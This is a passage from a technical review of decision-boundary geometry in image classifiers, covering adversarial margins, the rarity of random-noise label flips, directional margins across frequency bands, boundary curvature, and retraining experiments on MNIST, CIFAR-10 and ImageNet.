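The rule predicted distances well in tests on one MNIST network, one CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks. Fawzi and colleagues drew a random subspace for each of 1,000 images per network and searched it with a method similar to DeepFool. With m between a hundredth and a quarter of D, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. However, they estimated the margin with the same method, so an error that lengthened both distances by the same factor would not change the ratio. They also judged the curvature by eye, from two-dimensional slices in which the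 boundary looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

One demonstration used a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace had 1/228 as many dimensions as the picture. Adding a mixture of these words, too faint to see in the picture, changed its label from "potflower" to "pineapple".

### How rarely noise crosses a flat boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, ask how often noise of a given length changes the label. Their Theorem 1 covers a flat boundary at a distance ε from the picture and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it, with δ at least as large as ε. The probability that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

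½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(D/2).

The proof compares volumes. The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, which fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(δ² − ε²). A ball's volume is proportional to the D-th power of its radius, so the cap's share of the original ball is at most half of (√(δ² − ε²)/δ)^D, which is the formula above.

With 3,072 dimensions, the probability that random noise changes the label is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise is five times as long as the margin (δ = 5ε), and at most about 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times as long (δ = 10ε). On the cat picture, noise of the greater length changes each value by about 83 grey levels (root mean square), compared with 8 for the attack. Even with that much noise, a tester would need at least ten million noisy copies to expect one change of label.

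Sutton and colleagues also show that a classifier can be at the same time accurate, fragile and resistant to noise. Suppose the pictures in each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the balls' centres are 0.2 apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. In 3,072 dimensions, their theorems imply that this boundary mislabels at most one picture in ten million. All but about one in ten million pictures lie within 0.2 of the boundary, yet random noise drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 changes at most 0.1% of labels.

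The effect disappears if typical pictures lie close enough to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues cut a ball in half and make each half a class, with no gap between them. Most pictures are within about 1/√D of the boundary. Noise of length δ moves a picture about δ/√D towards or away from it, so both distances shrink at the same rate as D grows, and the chance that the noise changes the class stays well above zero. With a fixed gap between the halves, that chance falls exponentially with D.

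### Random noise on trained networks

Sutton and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs. They split each dataset into two-class problems, such as "aeroplane" against "cat", and trained a separate convolutional network for each. For ImageNet they used two ready-made networks and 20,480 images.

They first attacked each correctly classified image by computing the gradient of the loss at the original image, trying 256 evenly spaced perturbation lengths between 0 and 5 in that one direction, and recording the shortest that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of this length, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed its label.

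The table gives their results for test images. The noise columns cover only images whose predicted class the attack could change. For the first three datasets, each figure is a median over several two-class problems.

| Dataset | Flipped by attack | Noise, 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57% |
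| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

Random noise with twice the attack's length almost never crosses the boundary, even in 2,000 tries. Noise also succeeds less often on ImageNet, which fits the theory because those images have 150,528 values instead of 3,072.

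The CIFAR-10 figure of 41% comes from nine of the 45 pairs of classes. Across all 45, the median is 29%, and the rates range from 5% for "deer" against "horse" to 59% for "dog" against "truck".

### The flat boundary predicts far fewer flips

To compare these rates with Theorem 1, we have to multiply its limit by 2,000, because an image counts as flipped if even one draw succeeds.

| Test | Limit for one draw | Limit for 2,000 draws | Observed |
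|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 41% |
| ImageNet, 10 times | below 10⁻³²⁸ | below 10⁻³²⁵ | 1.4% to 2.5% |

The observed rates are far too high for flat boundaries at the distances the attack found, so either the boundaries are not flat or the distances are wrong. The experiments are consistent with the theorem that noise is inefficient, but they do not confirm its numbers.

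Noise would cross a boundary more often if it curved around the picture. In the extreme case, the boundary is a sphere centred on the picture, and any noise longer than the radius crosses it. But a boundary can also curve away from the picture, which makes noise less likely to cross it. Several flat pieces of boundary nearby would raise the rate only a little. Fifty pieces, all as close as the nearest one, would raise the limit for CIFAR-10 at ten times from 0.02% to about 1%.

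Overestimating the margin has a much larger effect. The attack follows one straight line and never recomputes the gradient, so the length it finds is an upper bound on the margin. If the true margin is half that length, noise at ten times the attack's length is twenty times as long as the margin. The upper limit on the probability that one draw crosses the boundary then rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 1%. For a flat boundary, the exact probability is about 0.3%, so at least one of 2,000 draws would flip the classification for nearly every such image.

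Even a smaller overestimate of the margin would explain the 41%. If the boundary is flat, random noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation has an even chance of flipping an image whose margin is about 61% of the perturbation's length. For noise five times as long, the margin has to be about 31%. The CIFAR-10 results would therefore fit flat boundaries if the attack overstated the margin by a factor of at least 1.6 for roughly four images in ten, and at least 3.3 for about one in forty.

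The attack certainly overestimated some margins. In the "bird" against "cat" problem, noise no longer than the attack itself flipped 0.26% of the images, so the boundary must have been closer than the attack had found. The 256 lengths are also about 0.02 apart, which can exaggerate the margins of the most fragile images. An image only 0.002 from the boundary would be recorded at ten times its true margin. If the boundaries on ImageNet were flat, the recorded margins would have to be roughly eleven times too large for the 1.4% to 2.5% of images that flipped, and the spacing could explain some of these cases.

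Two images from Sutton and colleagues illustrate the size of the error. Their attack on a cat image had a length of 1.94, and 4.15% of random perturbations ten times as long also changed the label. A flat boundary would produce that rate if it were about 0.61 away. For an aeroplane, the attack's length was 0.39 and the rate was 0.2%, which corresponds to a flat boundary 0.20 away.

Other evidence suggests that the attack may not be the only cause. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along the gradient, their distances were only 6% too long on average, though their network did not work on raw pixels and the gradient direction was less reliable far from the boundary. In the CIFAR-10 results, too, pairs with short attacks, such as "bird" and "cat" (0.37 on average), usually had low flip rates, while pairs with longer attacks often had high ones. If the boundaries were flat and the distances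 correct, the flip rate would depend only on the ratio of the noise to the margin.

A stronger attack brings the two sides closer together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from an exact relation for flat boundaries. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ per value causes an error rate of μ, then

ε = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

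with Φ⁻¹ as in the certificates from randomized smoothing. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, which is 24 times as far.

For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They compared it with the distance to the nearest misclassified input that projected gradient descent could find. For most images, the two values were related roughly as they would be if the boundary were flat. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this relationship, because its boundaries were farther away than its errors in noise implied.

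This suggests that overestimated margins explain much of the excess in Sutton and colleagues' results. The evidence isn't decisive, because Ford and colleagues used different networks, cut off distances at 1 and plotted medians over groups of 50 images. We can also infer little from their 1% error rate about noise that crosses the boundary once in millions of draws. Repeating the 2,000-draw test with distances from a minimum-norm attack would better distinguish the two explanations.

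### What a noise test can show

A tester learns almost nothing about the margin when random noise as long as the perturbation in question never changes the label. If 2,000 random draws of length δ all leave the label unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that such noise changes it less than 0.15% of the time. For a flat boundary, this gives a lower bound on the margin of about 5% of δ for a CIFAR-10 picture and less than 1% of δ for a 224-by-224 colour picture.

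Noise large enough to cause some errors is more informative, because the relation above converts the error rate into an estimated distance. This estimate can still miss the nearest boundary. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which gives an estimated distance of about 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at the same class succeeded at 0.189, but an untargeted attack reached another class, "indri", at only 0.024.

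Finding a rare boundary crossing near the original picture with random noise takes exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, as Sutton and colleagues argue. They say the same of methods that use noise to certify fragility, but randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it only needs to estimate how often the most common label appears.

Testing with random noise can also reveal that a defence only masks its gradients. If the defence had moved a nearly flat boundary farther away, errors in noise should have become rarer, so a lack of improvement is a warning sign. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that stronger attacks had already broken. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

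The test can mislead when the boundary is far from flat. Ford and colleagues found that the MNIST network adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues was more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary network but less accurate in noise, scoring 78.2% against the ordinary network's 96.9% at σ = 0.3. Earlier work had observed that this network thresholds pixels to nearly black or white, which protects it against small ℓ∞ changes but not larger ones.

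### Why training with noise is a weak remedy

The same geometry limits how useful noise is for training. Noise of length δ typically moves a picture only about δ/√D towards or away from a flat boundary. The noise would have to be about 100 long to move the cat picture by its whole margin of 1.80, and noise that large would obscure the picture.

Sutton and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with noise of several sizes and repeated their measurements on nine two-class problems. With noise from a ball of radius 3.2, the average length of successful attacks on test images fell in all nine. With a radius of 32, it rose in six and fell in three, and accuracy dropped by 5 to 19 percentage points. They conclude that the benefit of training with noise does not justify the loss of accuracy.

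Two features of the experiment make training with noise look worse than it might be. Nearly all the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so training included almost no clean images. Sutton and colleagues also judged robustness mainly by the share of images that an attack of length up to 5 could flip. That limit is ten times the usual ℓ2 reference distance, so a margin could grow from 0.5 to 1 without changing the share. The average attack length is more sensitive, but it covers only images that the network still classifies correctly and that the attack can flip.

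Ford and colleagues varied the strength of the noise (σ) from picture to picture, between zero and a set maximum, and got better results. Their noise-trained networks had larger margins than ordinary ones, though adversarial training increased the margins more. On ImageNet, training with σ up to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy only from 75.9% to 74.2%. But on CIFAR-10 pictures with severely altered contrast, training with σ up to 0.1 cut accuracy from 86% to 19%.

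High accuracy on noisy training pictures also did not carry over fully to new ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but 77.5% on noisy test pictures. Large margins would require much lower error rates. If a flat boundary were 5 away, the error rate at σ = 0.6 would be below 10⁻¹⁵, and no training run draws enough noisy pictures to measure errors that rare.

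More data may help. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on practically unlimited examples of an artificial visual task whose true boundary they knew. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when they allowed only perturbations that produced another valid picture of the task. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect without that restriction, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also find the pictures hard to classify.

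## Measured margins along different directions

To estimate a directional margin, researchers confine an attack to a chosen direction or subspace and record how far it moves the input before the label changes. This can show which directions lead to a nearby boundary, which a noise test cannot do because it mixes thousands of directions.

### DeepFool inside a subspace

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adapted DeepFool for this purpose. An attacker confined to a subspace S can use only the part of the gradient that lies in S, so that part replaces the full gradient in both DeepFool's distance estimate and its step. For a linear classifier with two classes the result is exact:

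directional margin = score gap / ‖P_S(w)‖₂,

where w is the weight vector and P_S(w) is the part of it inside S. Suppose an attacker may change only the red values of the cat picture. Then 1,024 of the 3,072 weights count, and their length is 0.32 instead of 0.554. The boundary is 3.13 away instead of 1.80. If S contained no part of the weights, no change within it could ever alter the label.

The algorithm repeats these steps on a deep network, and the distance it returns is an upper bound on the directional margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also let pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1, because they wanted to locate the boundary rather than produce plausible images. Some of the larger distances they measured may therefore be to points that no image file could store.

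### A dataset with one useful direction

The first test of the method used artificial data with a known direction separating the classes. Each example is a list of 100 numbers. The value along the separating direction is +ε for one class and −ε for the other, with ε = 5. The values along the 99 perpendicular directions are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation of the whole dataset keeps the separating direction from lining up with any single input value.

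They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 units each on 10,000 such examples, and it classified every test example correctly. They measured directional margins for 1,000 examples and repeated the test with logistic regression, whose decision boundary is flat.

| Where the example may move | Network, 5th percentile | Network, median | Network, 95th percentile | Logistic regression, median |
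|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the useful direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 | 2.49 |
| In all 99 perpendicular directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 | 38.3 |
| In a random 3-dimensional subspace of those 99 | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 | 193.0 |
| In a random 3-dimensional subspace of all 100 | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 | 12.08 |

The first row does not fit the definition of the data. If one class sits at +5 and the other at −5, a boundary halfway between them is 5 away from both, not 2.50. The paper's text gives the median margin as ε/2, which fits the table but not the definition. For logistic regression, 90% of the distances along the useful direction lie between 2.39 and 2.60, so both classes must be about 2.5 from the boundary and 5 from each other. Most likely the examples were at ±2.5, and ε was the distance between the classes. The comparison between directions holds under either definition.

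The paper's explanation of the last row contains a second error. It says the distance in a random subspace is of the order of √(S/D) times the shortest distance in any direction, where S is the subspace's number of dimensions and D is the total. Fawzi and colleagues derived the inverse factor, √(D/S). With three dimensions out of 100 and a shortest distance of about 2.5, the printed factor would put the boundary 0.43 away, which is impossible because it is less than the shortest distance. The correct factor gives 14.4. Logistic regression is close to that at 12.08, while the network's median is about twice as large.

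An ideal classifier would have no boundary in the 99 useless directions. The measured distances are finite partly because the training set is finite. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive this for a very simple linear classifier, whose weight vector is the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Over N examples at ±ε in the useful direction, the useful weight adds up to Nε, while the noise in each other direction mostly cancels and leaves about √N. With N = 10,000 and ε = 2.5, the useful weight is 25,000 and the 99 useless weights have a combined length of about 1,000. Chance correlations between noise and labels are therefore enough to put the boundary about 63 away in the useless directions.

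The network's boundary is much closer than that, at 12.36. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call the network approximately invariant in these directions, but the noise parts of two examples typically differ by about 14, so in the worst useless direction the boundary still lies within the ordinary spread of the data. The table does support a large difference between directions. An attacker who can choose among 99 useless directions must move an example five times as far as along the single useful one. With only three to choose from, the attacker must move it about forty times as far.

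The subspaces in the last two rows are both random and three-dimensional, but the network's boundary is 102 away in one and 28 away in the other. The only systematic difference is that the second may contain a small part of the useful direction, typically 17% of its length. This is enough to hide how far away the boundary is in the other directions, so a researcher who measures along badly chosen axes will find similar distances everywhere.

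### Broad and fine patterns in photographs

For photographs, nobody can list the useful directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The lowest frequency is a uniform tone, low frequencies are broad gradations of light and dark, and the highest frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, so they can serve as new axes for the input space.

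On CIFAR-10 the patterns form a 32-by-32 grid, with the broadest in one corner and the finest in the opposite corner. A frequency band is an 8-by-8 block on the diagonal between these corners, taken in all three colour channels, so it has 192 dimensions. Each block starts two patterns further along the diagonal than the last, so neighbouring bands overlap. On ImageNet the blocks are 16-by-16, which gives each band 768 of the 150,528 dimensions, and they do not overlap.

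All bands within a dataset have the same number of dimensions, so a flat boundary facing a random direction would be about equally far away in each. By the √(D/m) rule, that distance would be 4 times the margin on CIFAR-10 and 14 times on ImageNet. As a control, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the wave patterns with random axes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the distances were about the same in every subspace.

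With the wave patterns, the networks differed by dataset:

- On MNIST, the boundary was close in the low-frequency bands and far away in the high-frequency ones.
- On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.
- On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even, so the boundary was fairly close in fine patterns as well as broad ones.

Other network architectures gave similar curves on the same dataset, as did off-diagonal bands. Training and test images were nearly the same distance from the decision boundary, so small margins also occur on images the networks were trained on.

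The ImageNet result fits the label-only attack of Liu and colleagues, in which a smooth starting pattern crossed ResNet-50's boundary at about a quarter of the distance that random noise needed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the small low-frequency margins explain why attacks limited to low frequencies need fewer queries. One of them, Modas, describes image classifiers in general as more sensitive to small low-frequency perturbations than to high-frequency ones in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), but the group's CIFAR-10 networks fit that description poorly.

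Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take a small margin in a frequency band as a sign that the network uses discriminative features there. On CIFAR-10, this would mean that the networks use fine detail that human vision is not very sensitive to. The measurements alone do not establish the cause, since a network's design could also make it more responsive to some frequencies than others. To separate these two explanations, they altered the training data and measured the margins again.

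### Fifty perpendicular directions around one picture

Paiton and colleagues used directions specific to each image, unlike frequency bands, which are the same for every image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for a series of nearby points on the decision boundary, each in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They used ten images from each of the ten classes, all of which the networks classified correctly.

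Paiton and colleagues' optimiser keeps every altered picture within the valid pixel range while it searches. Many earlier methods clip the pixel values afterwards, which changes the direction of a perturbation. Paiton and colleagues used 100 MNIST images to check the directions that Tramèr and colleagues had counted, and found that no two were exactly perpendicular after clipping.

The researchers stopped the search to save computation once it had found fifty directions for all 100 images. They report accuracy at several perturbation lengths for the first ten directions. Dividing these figures by the accuracy on clean images gives the number of images, out of 100, with a boundary point within each ℓ2 distance. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one.

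| Direction | Standard, within 0.1 | Standard, within 0.25 | Standard, within 0.5 | Adversarially trained, within 0.5 | Adversarially trained, within 1 | Adversarially trained, within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 98 | 100 | 28 | 60 | 97 |
| 2nd | 34 | 95 | 100 | 7 | 40 | 94 |
| 5th | 17 | 92 | 100 | 4 | 28 | 85 |
| 10th | 12 | 89 | 100 | 4 | 19 | 81 |

On the standard network, the median distance is a little over 0.1 in the first direction and still below 0.25 in the tenth. A distance of 0.25 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about one grey level per value. On the adversarially trained network, the median is between 0.5 and 1 in the first direction and between 1 and 2 in the tenth.

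The distances kept growing beyond the tenth direction, but more and more slowly. Perturbations for the standard network were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at around the twentieth. Length is a poor measure of visibility. A ship altered by a perturbation of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by one of length 1.2 was still plainly a horse.

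If every boundary were flat, this search could find at most nine points with ten classes, ignoring limits on pixel values. Flat boundaries could therefore account for most of the first ten directions, so the table by itself is weak evidence of curvature. The slow growth over fifty directions is stronger evidence because it is much harder to explain with nine flat surfaces.

The boundary may be close along the perpendicular axes of a subspace but far away in the directions between them. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions inside each subspace and used a binary search to find the boundary along each one. The distances rose smoothly with the number of dimensions. For one image, they repeated the draw ten times in the full fifty-dimensional subspace. The average distance was 0.093 and varied by less than 1% between draws. For some images, however, the boundary was much farther away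 between the axes than along them.

The averages leave out many of the sampled directions because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range. As few as 40% of the directions had such a point on the standard network, and as few as 60% on the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably farthest along the discarded directions. If the boundary were flat, half of all directions would never reach it. The finding that the boundary is close within the subspace therefore applies only to directions that reach it within the valid pixel range.

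The search is greedy, so each new direction depends on all the earlier ones, and a different first choice could lead to a different set of fifty. Each measured distance is an upper bound on the actual distance to the boundary in the directions still available. A second, larger network gave similar results, but both are residual networks, and Paiton and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each.

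The MNIST experiments used 500 images and five trained copies of each network, and distances to the boundary varied less between copies than between images. The boundary was close in far fewer directions than on CIFAR-10. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than thirty directions. On the standard network, 98% of images had a boundary point within a distance of 2 in the first direction, about half did in the third, and 5% did in the tenth. The pixel range restricts the search more on MNIST because most pixels are nearly black or white and can change in only one direction. For the standard network, 90% of the directions sampled in six-dimensional subspaces reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range.

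### Which way the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature at ten points for each of 50 images. A circle of radius R has a curvature of 1/R, and a flat surface has a curvature of zero. At each point, a boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. The calculation needs a smooth function, but the boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, so they trained networks with smooth units instead.

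The sign of a curvature depends on convention. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", which is ambiguous, but their formula gives a positive value for a sphere centred on the picture. Positive curvature therefore means that the boundary wraps around the picture, and negative curvature means that it bends away. Paiton and colleagues add that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the picture. In the earlier ellipse example, the radius of curvature at (2, 0) is 0.5 but the starting point is 1 away, so the boundary bends back sharply enough for other parts of it to be closer to the starting point.

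At every boundary point Mickisch and colleagues measured, the boundary curved around the image in some directions and away from it in others. On standard networks, the average curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative. They cite earlier work that found the same tendency on boundaries that were flat in most directions and curved in only a few. The boundary curved more strongly, both positively and negatively, along the first ten directions the search found for each image than along random directions. It had less average curvature at points on a line between two ordinary test images than at points near adversarial examples.

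The mixture of signs helps explain how fifty perpendicular directions can all reach a boundary. If the surface bent away from the picture in every direction, it would lie entirely on the far side of a plane through its point nearest the picture, and moving parallel to that plane would never reach it. The later directions must therefore lead to parts of the boundary that wrap around the picture or to separate pieces, such as the boundaries of other classes.

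Curvature could have caused the excess of label changes in Sutton and colleagues' noise tests only if the boundary wrapped around the pictures. The negative average curvature does not support this, so overestimated margins are the more likely cause. This evidence is only indirect, because the two groups tested different networks and the average could hide strongly positive curvature in a few directions that matter for noise.

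Adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries than standard networks, both near adversarial examples and between ordinary test images. The difference was larger in the subspaces found by the search than in random ones.

Earlier studies used other formulas for curvature, and Paiton and colleagues tested two of them on spheres, whose curvature is known. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every principal curvature should be 1. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150 on average, and one by Poole and colleagues from 2016 was off by 0.1. An error of 0.1 is exactly what results when nine values are correct and the formula adds a tenth that is zero, so in 3,072 dimensions it would shrink to about 0.0003. The two formulas differ only in that the thesis does not rescale the gradient to length 1. If that omission is a misprint, the published measurements may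 be sounder than the test suggests.

### Few directions or a large subspace

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close within "large" subspaces, while Mickisch and colleagues had inferred that it is close in only a "few" directions. These findings can both be right because fifty dimensions is many compared with the single direction of a flat boundary, but only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions in a CIFAR-10 image.

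The two descriptions also lead to the same conclusion about noise. A random perturbation typically has only √(50/3,072), or about 13%, of its length inside a given fifty-dimensional subspace, so it has to be about eight times as long as the distance it moves a picture within that subspace. A network can therefore tolerate noise several times longer than its margin even if the boundary is close throughout the subspace.

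The computation stopped after 50 directions, so the true number with small margins may be larger. The search first took the directions with the smallest margins it could find, so the remaining 3,022 should generally be less dangerous.

*Neural Expansion* (2026), a study of why networks classify new pictures correctly, ranks the directions around a picture by how strongly the network's last hidden layer responds to a tiny step along each. On a CIFAR-10 network, only 10 to 15 directions produced a clearly measurable response. This is compatible with the fifty directions because the ranking describes the network's slope only at the picture itself. A direction that is almost flat there can become steep closer to the boundary, much as the slope doubled along the way in the circle example.

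### How the distances change during training

Mickisch and colleagues tracked the margin during training, whereas the measurements above describe finished networks. After every epoch (one pass through the training set), they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. If DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded.

Before training, with random weights, the images lay very close to the decision boundary. The average margin jumped after the first epoch and then declined. The decline was steepest at first but continued in late epochs, when the error rates barely changed. This pattern held in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, for training and test images alike.

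The margins shrank while the error on test images was still falling, so overfitting is a poor explanation. Limited capacity does not explain the shrinkage well either, since networks of the same design kept larger margins under adversarial training.

Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss function is partly why the average margin shrinks during training. It penalises wrong answers, so training pulls the boundary towards the images that the network still gets wrong. Once the boundary has passed such an image, the network classifies it correctly, but with a tiny margin that lowers the average. This can't be the whole cause, because the boundary also moved closer to images that the network already classified correctly.

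The published graphs cover a convolutional and a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a fully connected network on MNIST. The decline was small on MNIST. The paper reports the same trend for CIFAR-10 but leaves the details for a later version. It includes no check of DeepFool against a stronger attack. If DeepFool overestimates margins more in early epochs than in late ones, part of the decline would be measurement error.

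*Neural Expansion* suggests how a network can improve while its margins shrink. It measures the generalization interval, the distance from a picture to the decision boundary along a single direction. On an MNIST network, the intervals were about 7 in all the ranked directions after one epoch. After fifty epochs, they were shorter in the most sensitive directions and longer in the others, and the average was about 11.5. The search stopped at a distance of 20, so the true average may be higher. The margin depends only on the closest direction, so it can shrink while the boundary moves away in most others. That would leave more room for harmless variation between pictures of the same class, but also make a well-aimed perturbation more effective.

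The intervals come from only 50 correctly classified images and one small network. *Neural Expansion* also reports that the intervals lengthened along both its ranked directions and random ones, but faster along the ranked ones.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, propose measuring how much boundary lies near the data, regardless of direction. They draw random points from small cubes around the training pictures and calculate the share that lie within a tiny distance of the boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share is proportional to the boundary's surface area inside the cubes. A boundary with many folds has more area than a smooth one.

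They applied this to networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In convolutional networks, the area near the training pictures was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The area around boundary points between pictures of different classes generally grew with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

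These estimates are in principle lower bounds, because Burfitt and colleagues searched for the boundary with the fast gradient sign method, which can miss it. They noticed that gradients away from the boundary often vanished in networks trained for too long. In most experiments they also trained networks with higher dropout rates for longer, so part of the apparent drop in area could be due to the attack failing to find the boundary.

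Boundary area is not a substitute for the margin, because a network could have little boundary area in the cube around a picture and still have a boundary right next to the picture. In the cubes that Burfitt and colleagues used for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a typical random point is about 1.6 from the picture at the centre. Paiton and colleagues found a median boundary distance of a little over 0.1 on their standard network. Nearly all the sampled points are therefore much farther from the picture than the nearest boundary is.

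## Experiments that change the training data

Small margins could come from the training data, the network's design or the training algorithm. To find out which, researchers change the data, keep the rest as similar as they can, retrain the network and compare the margins.

### Swapping broad and fine patterns

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the network's design explains why margins on MNIST and ImageNet were small along broad wave patterns and large along fine ones. They reversed the grid of pattern strengths in each picture, so the finest pattern took the strength of the broadest and vice versa. The reversal only rearranges perpendicular axes, so it loses no information and preserves the ℓ2 distance between any two pictures.

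New networks learned the swapped pictures almost as well as the originals. Accuracy went from 99.35% to 99.34% for a small MNIST network and from 93.0% to 91.2% for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. It fell further on ImageNet, from 76.2% to 68.1%, but that run stopped after 68 of its 90 planned epochs.

Networks trained on the swapped versions of MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at high frequencies and large margins at low ones, so margins depend on the training data and not only on the network's design. The swap barely changed the margins on CIFAR-10 because they were already similar at all frequencies.

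The new margin curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. They would have been if the network's design and training treated all directions alike, so the design and training probably also have some influence on the margins.

### Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10

If CIFAR-10 networks have small margins in fine patterns because they use information there, removing that information from the training data should move the decision boundary farther away in those patterns. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the 16-by-16 block of broadest patterns from each picture's 32-by-32 grid and trained three networks on the filtered pictures.

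| Network | Trained and tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on filtered | Trained on filtered, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% | 89.7% |

Networks trained without fine detail lost three to five percentage points of accuracy, but networks trained with it relied on it heavily and lost between 28 and 66 points when it was removed. The paper's main text gives only the DenseNet-121 result, 27.45% accuracy, which is the most extreme of the three.

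The DenseNet-121 trained on filtered pictures had much larger margins in fine patterns. Training a network on the originals and then for a few more epochs on filtered pictures had the same effect, and its accuracy on the originals was still 90.8%. The small margins in fine patterns were therefore not a permanent result of the network's design or early training.

In a further experiment, a DenseNet-121 trained on a mixture of pictures with only broad patterns and pictures with only fine ones scored 86.6% on the broad ones and 57.3% on the fine ones. After 30 more epochs on broad patterns alone, accuracy on the fine ones fell to 10.0%, which is chance, and the margins in fine patterns grew. Another 30 epochs on the mixture raised that accuracy to 59.1% and shrank the margins again.

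Filtering out fine patterns removes both their variation and any information they carry about the class, so these experiments can't show which of the two mattered. A cleaner test would shuffle the fine detail between pictures, so that it still varied but no longer helped predict the label. The artificial dataset with one useful direction comes closer to this test, because its useless directions varied and the boundary was still much farther away along them.

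### Information that a network leaves unused

A network can have a large margin in a direction that contains useful information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the 14-by-14 block of broadest patterns from MNIST and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. It correctly classified 98.7% of test digits filtered in the same way, so the fine patterns are enough to identify nearly every digit. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST still have large margins along those fine patterns because they mostly use the broad ones.

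An artificial dataset shows how abruptly a network can switch between two sources of information. Each example is a list of 100 numbers, and two directions each separate the classes perfectly:

- Along direction A, one class sits at +ε and the other at −ε, where ε is small.
- Along direction B, the classes alternate every 10 units, at twelve positions from −60 to 50.

The other 98 directions contain only noise. One flat boundary can separate the classes along A, while separating them along B requires a boundary between each pair of neighbouring groups.

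When ε was below 0.2, the network almost ignored direction A and used the alternating pattern. It switched suddenly near ε = 0.5, and above that it separated the classes along A alone. Test accuracy was 100% throughout, which rules out overfitting, and new random seeds gave the same result.

The groups along B are 10 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from every example. Just after the switch, the network instead used a boundary at most about 0.5 away. Since the data allowed a margin ten times larger, the data alone did not determine the margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that the training algorithm favours solutions in which a straight path within one region connects examples of the same class.

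### Moving 100 training images

In another test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed only 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, chosen at random. They started with a trained ResNet-18 that had 90% test accuracy and replaced each chosen image with a copy that DeepFool had moved to the network's decision boundary. The copies kept their correct labels. The researchers then continued training the network on the full modified set.

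Test accuracy stayed at 90%, but the boundary around the 100 images moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbation. The boundary changed far less around 1,000 unaltered training images, so extra training alone does not explain the shift.

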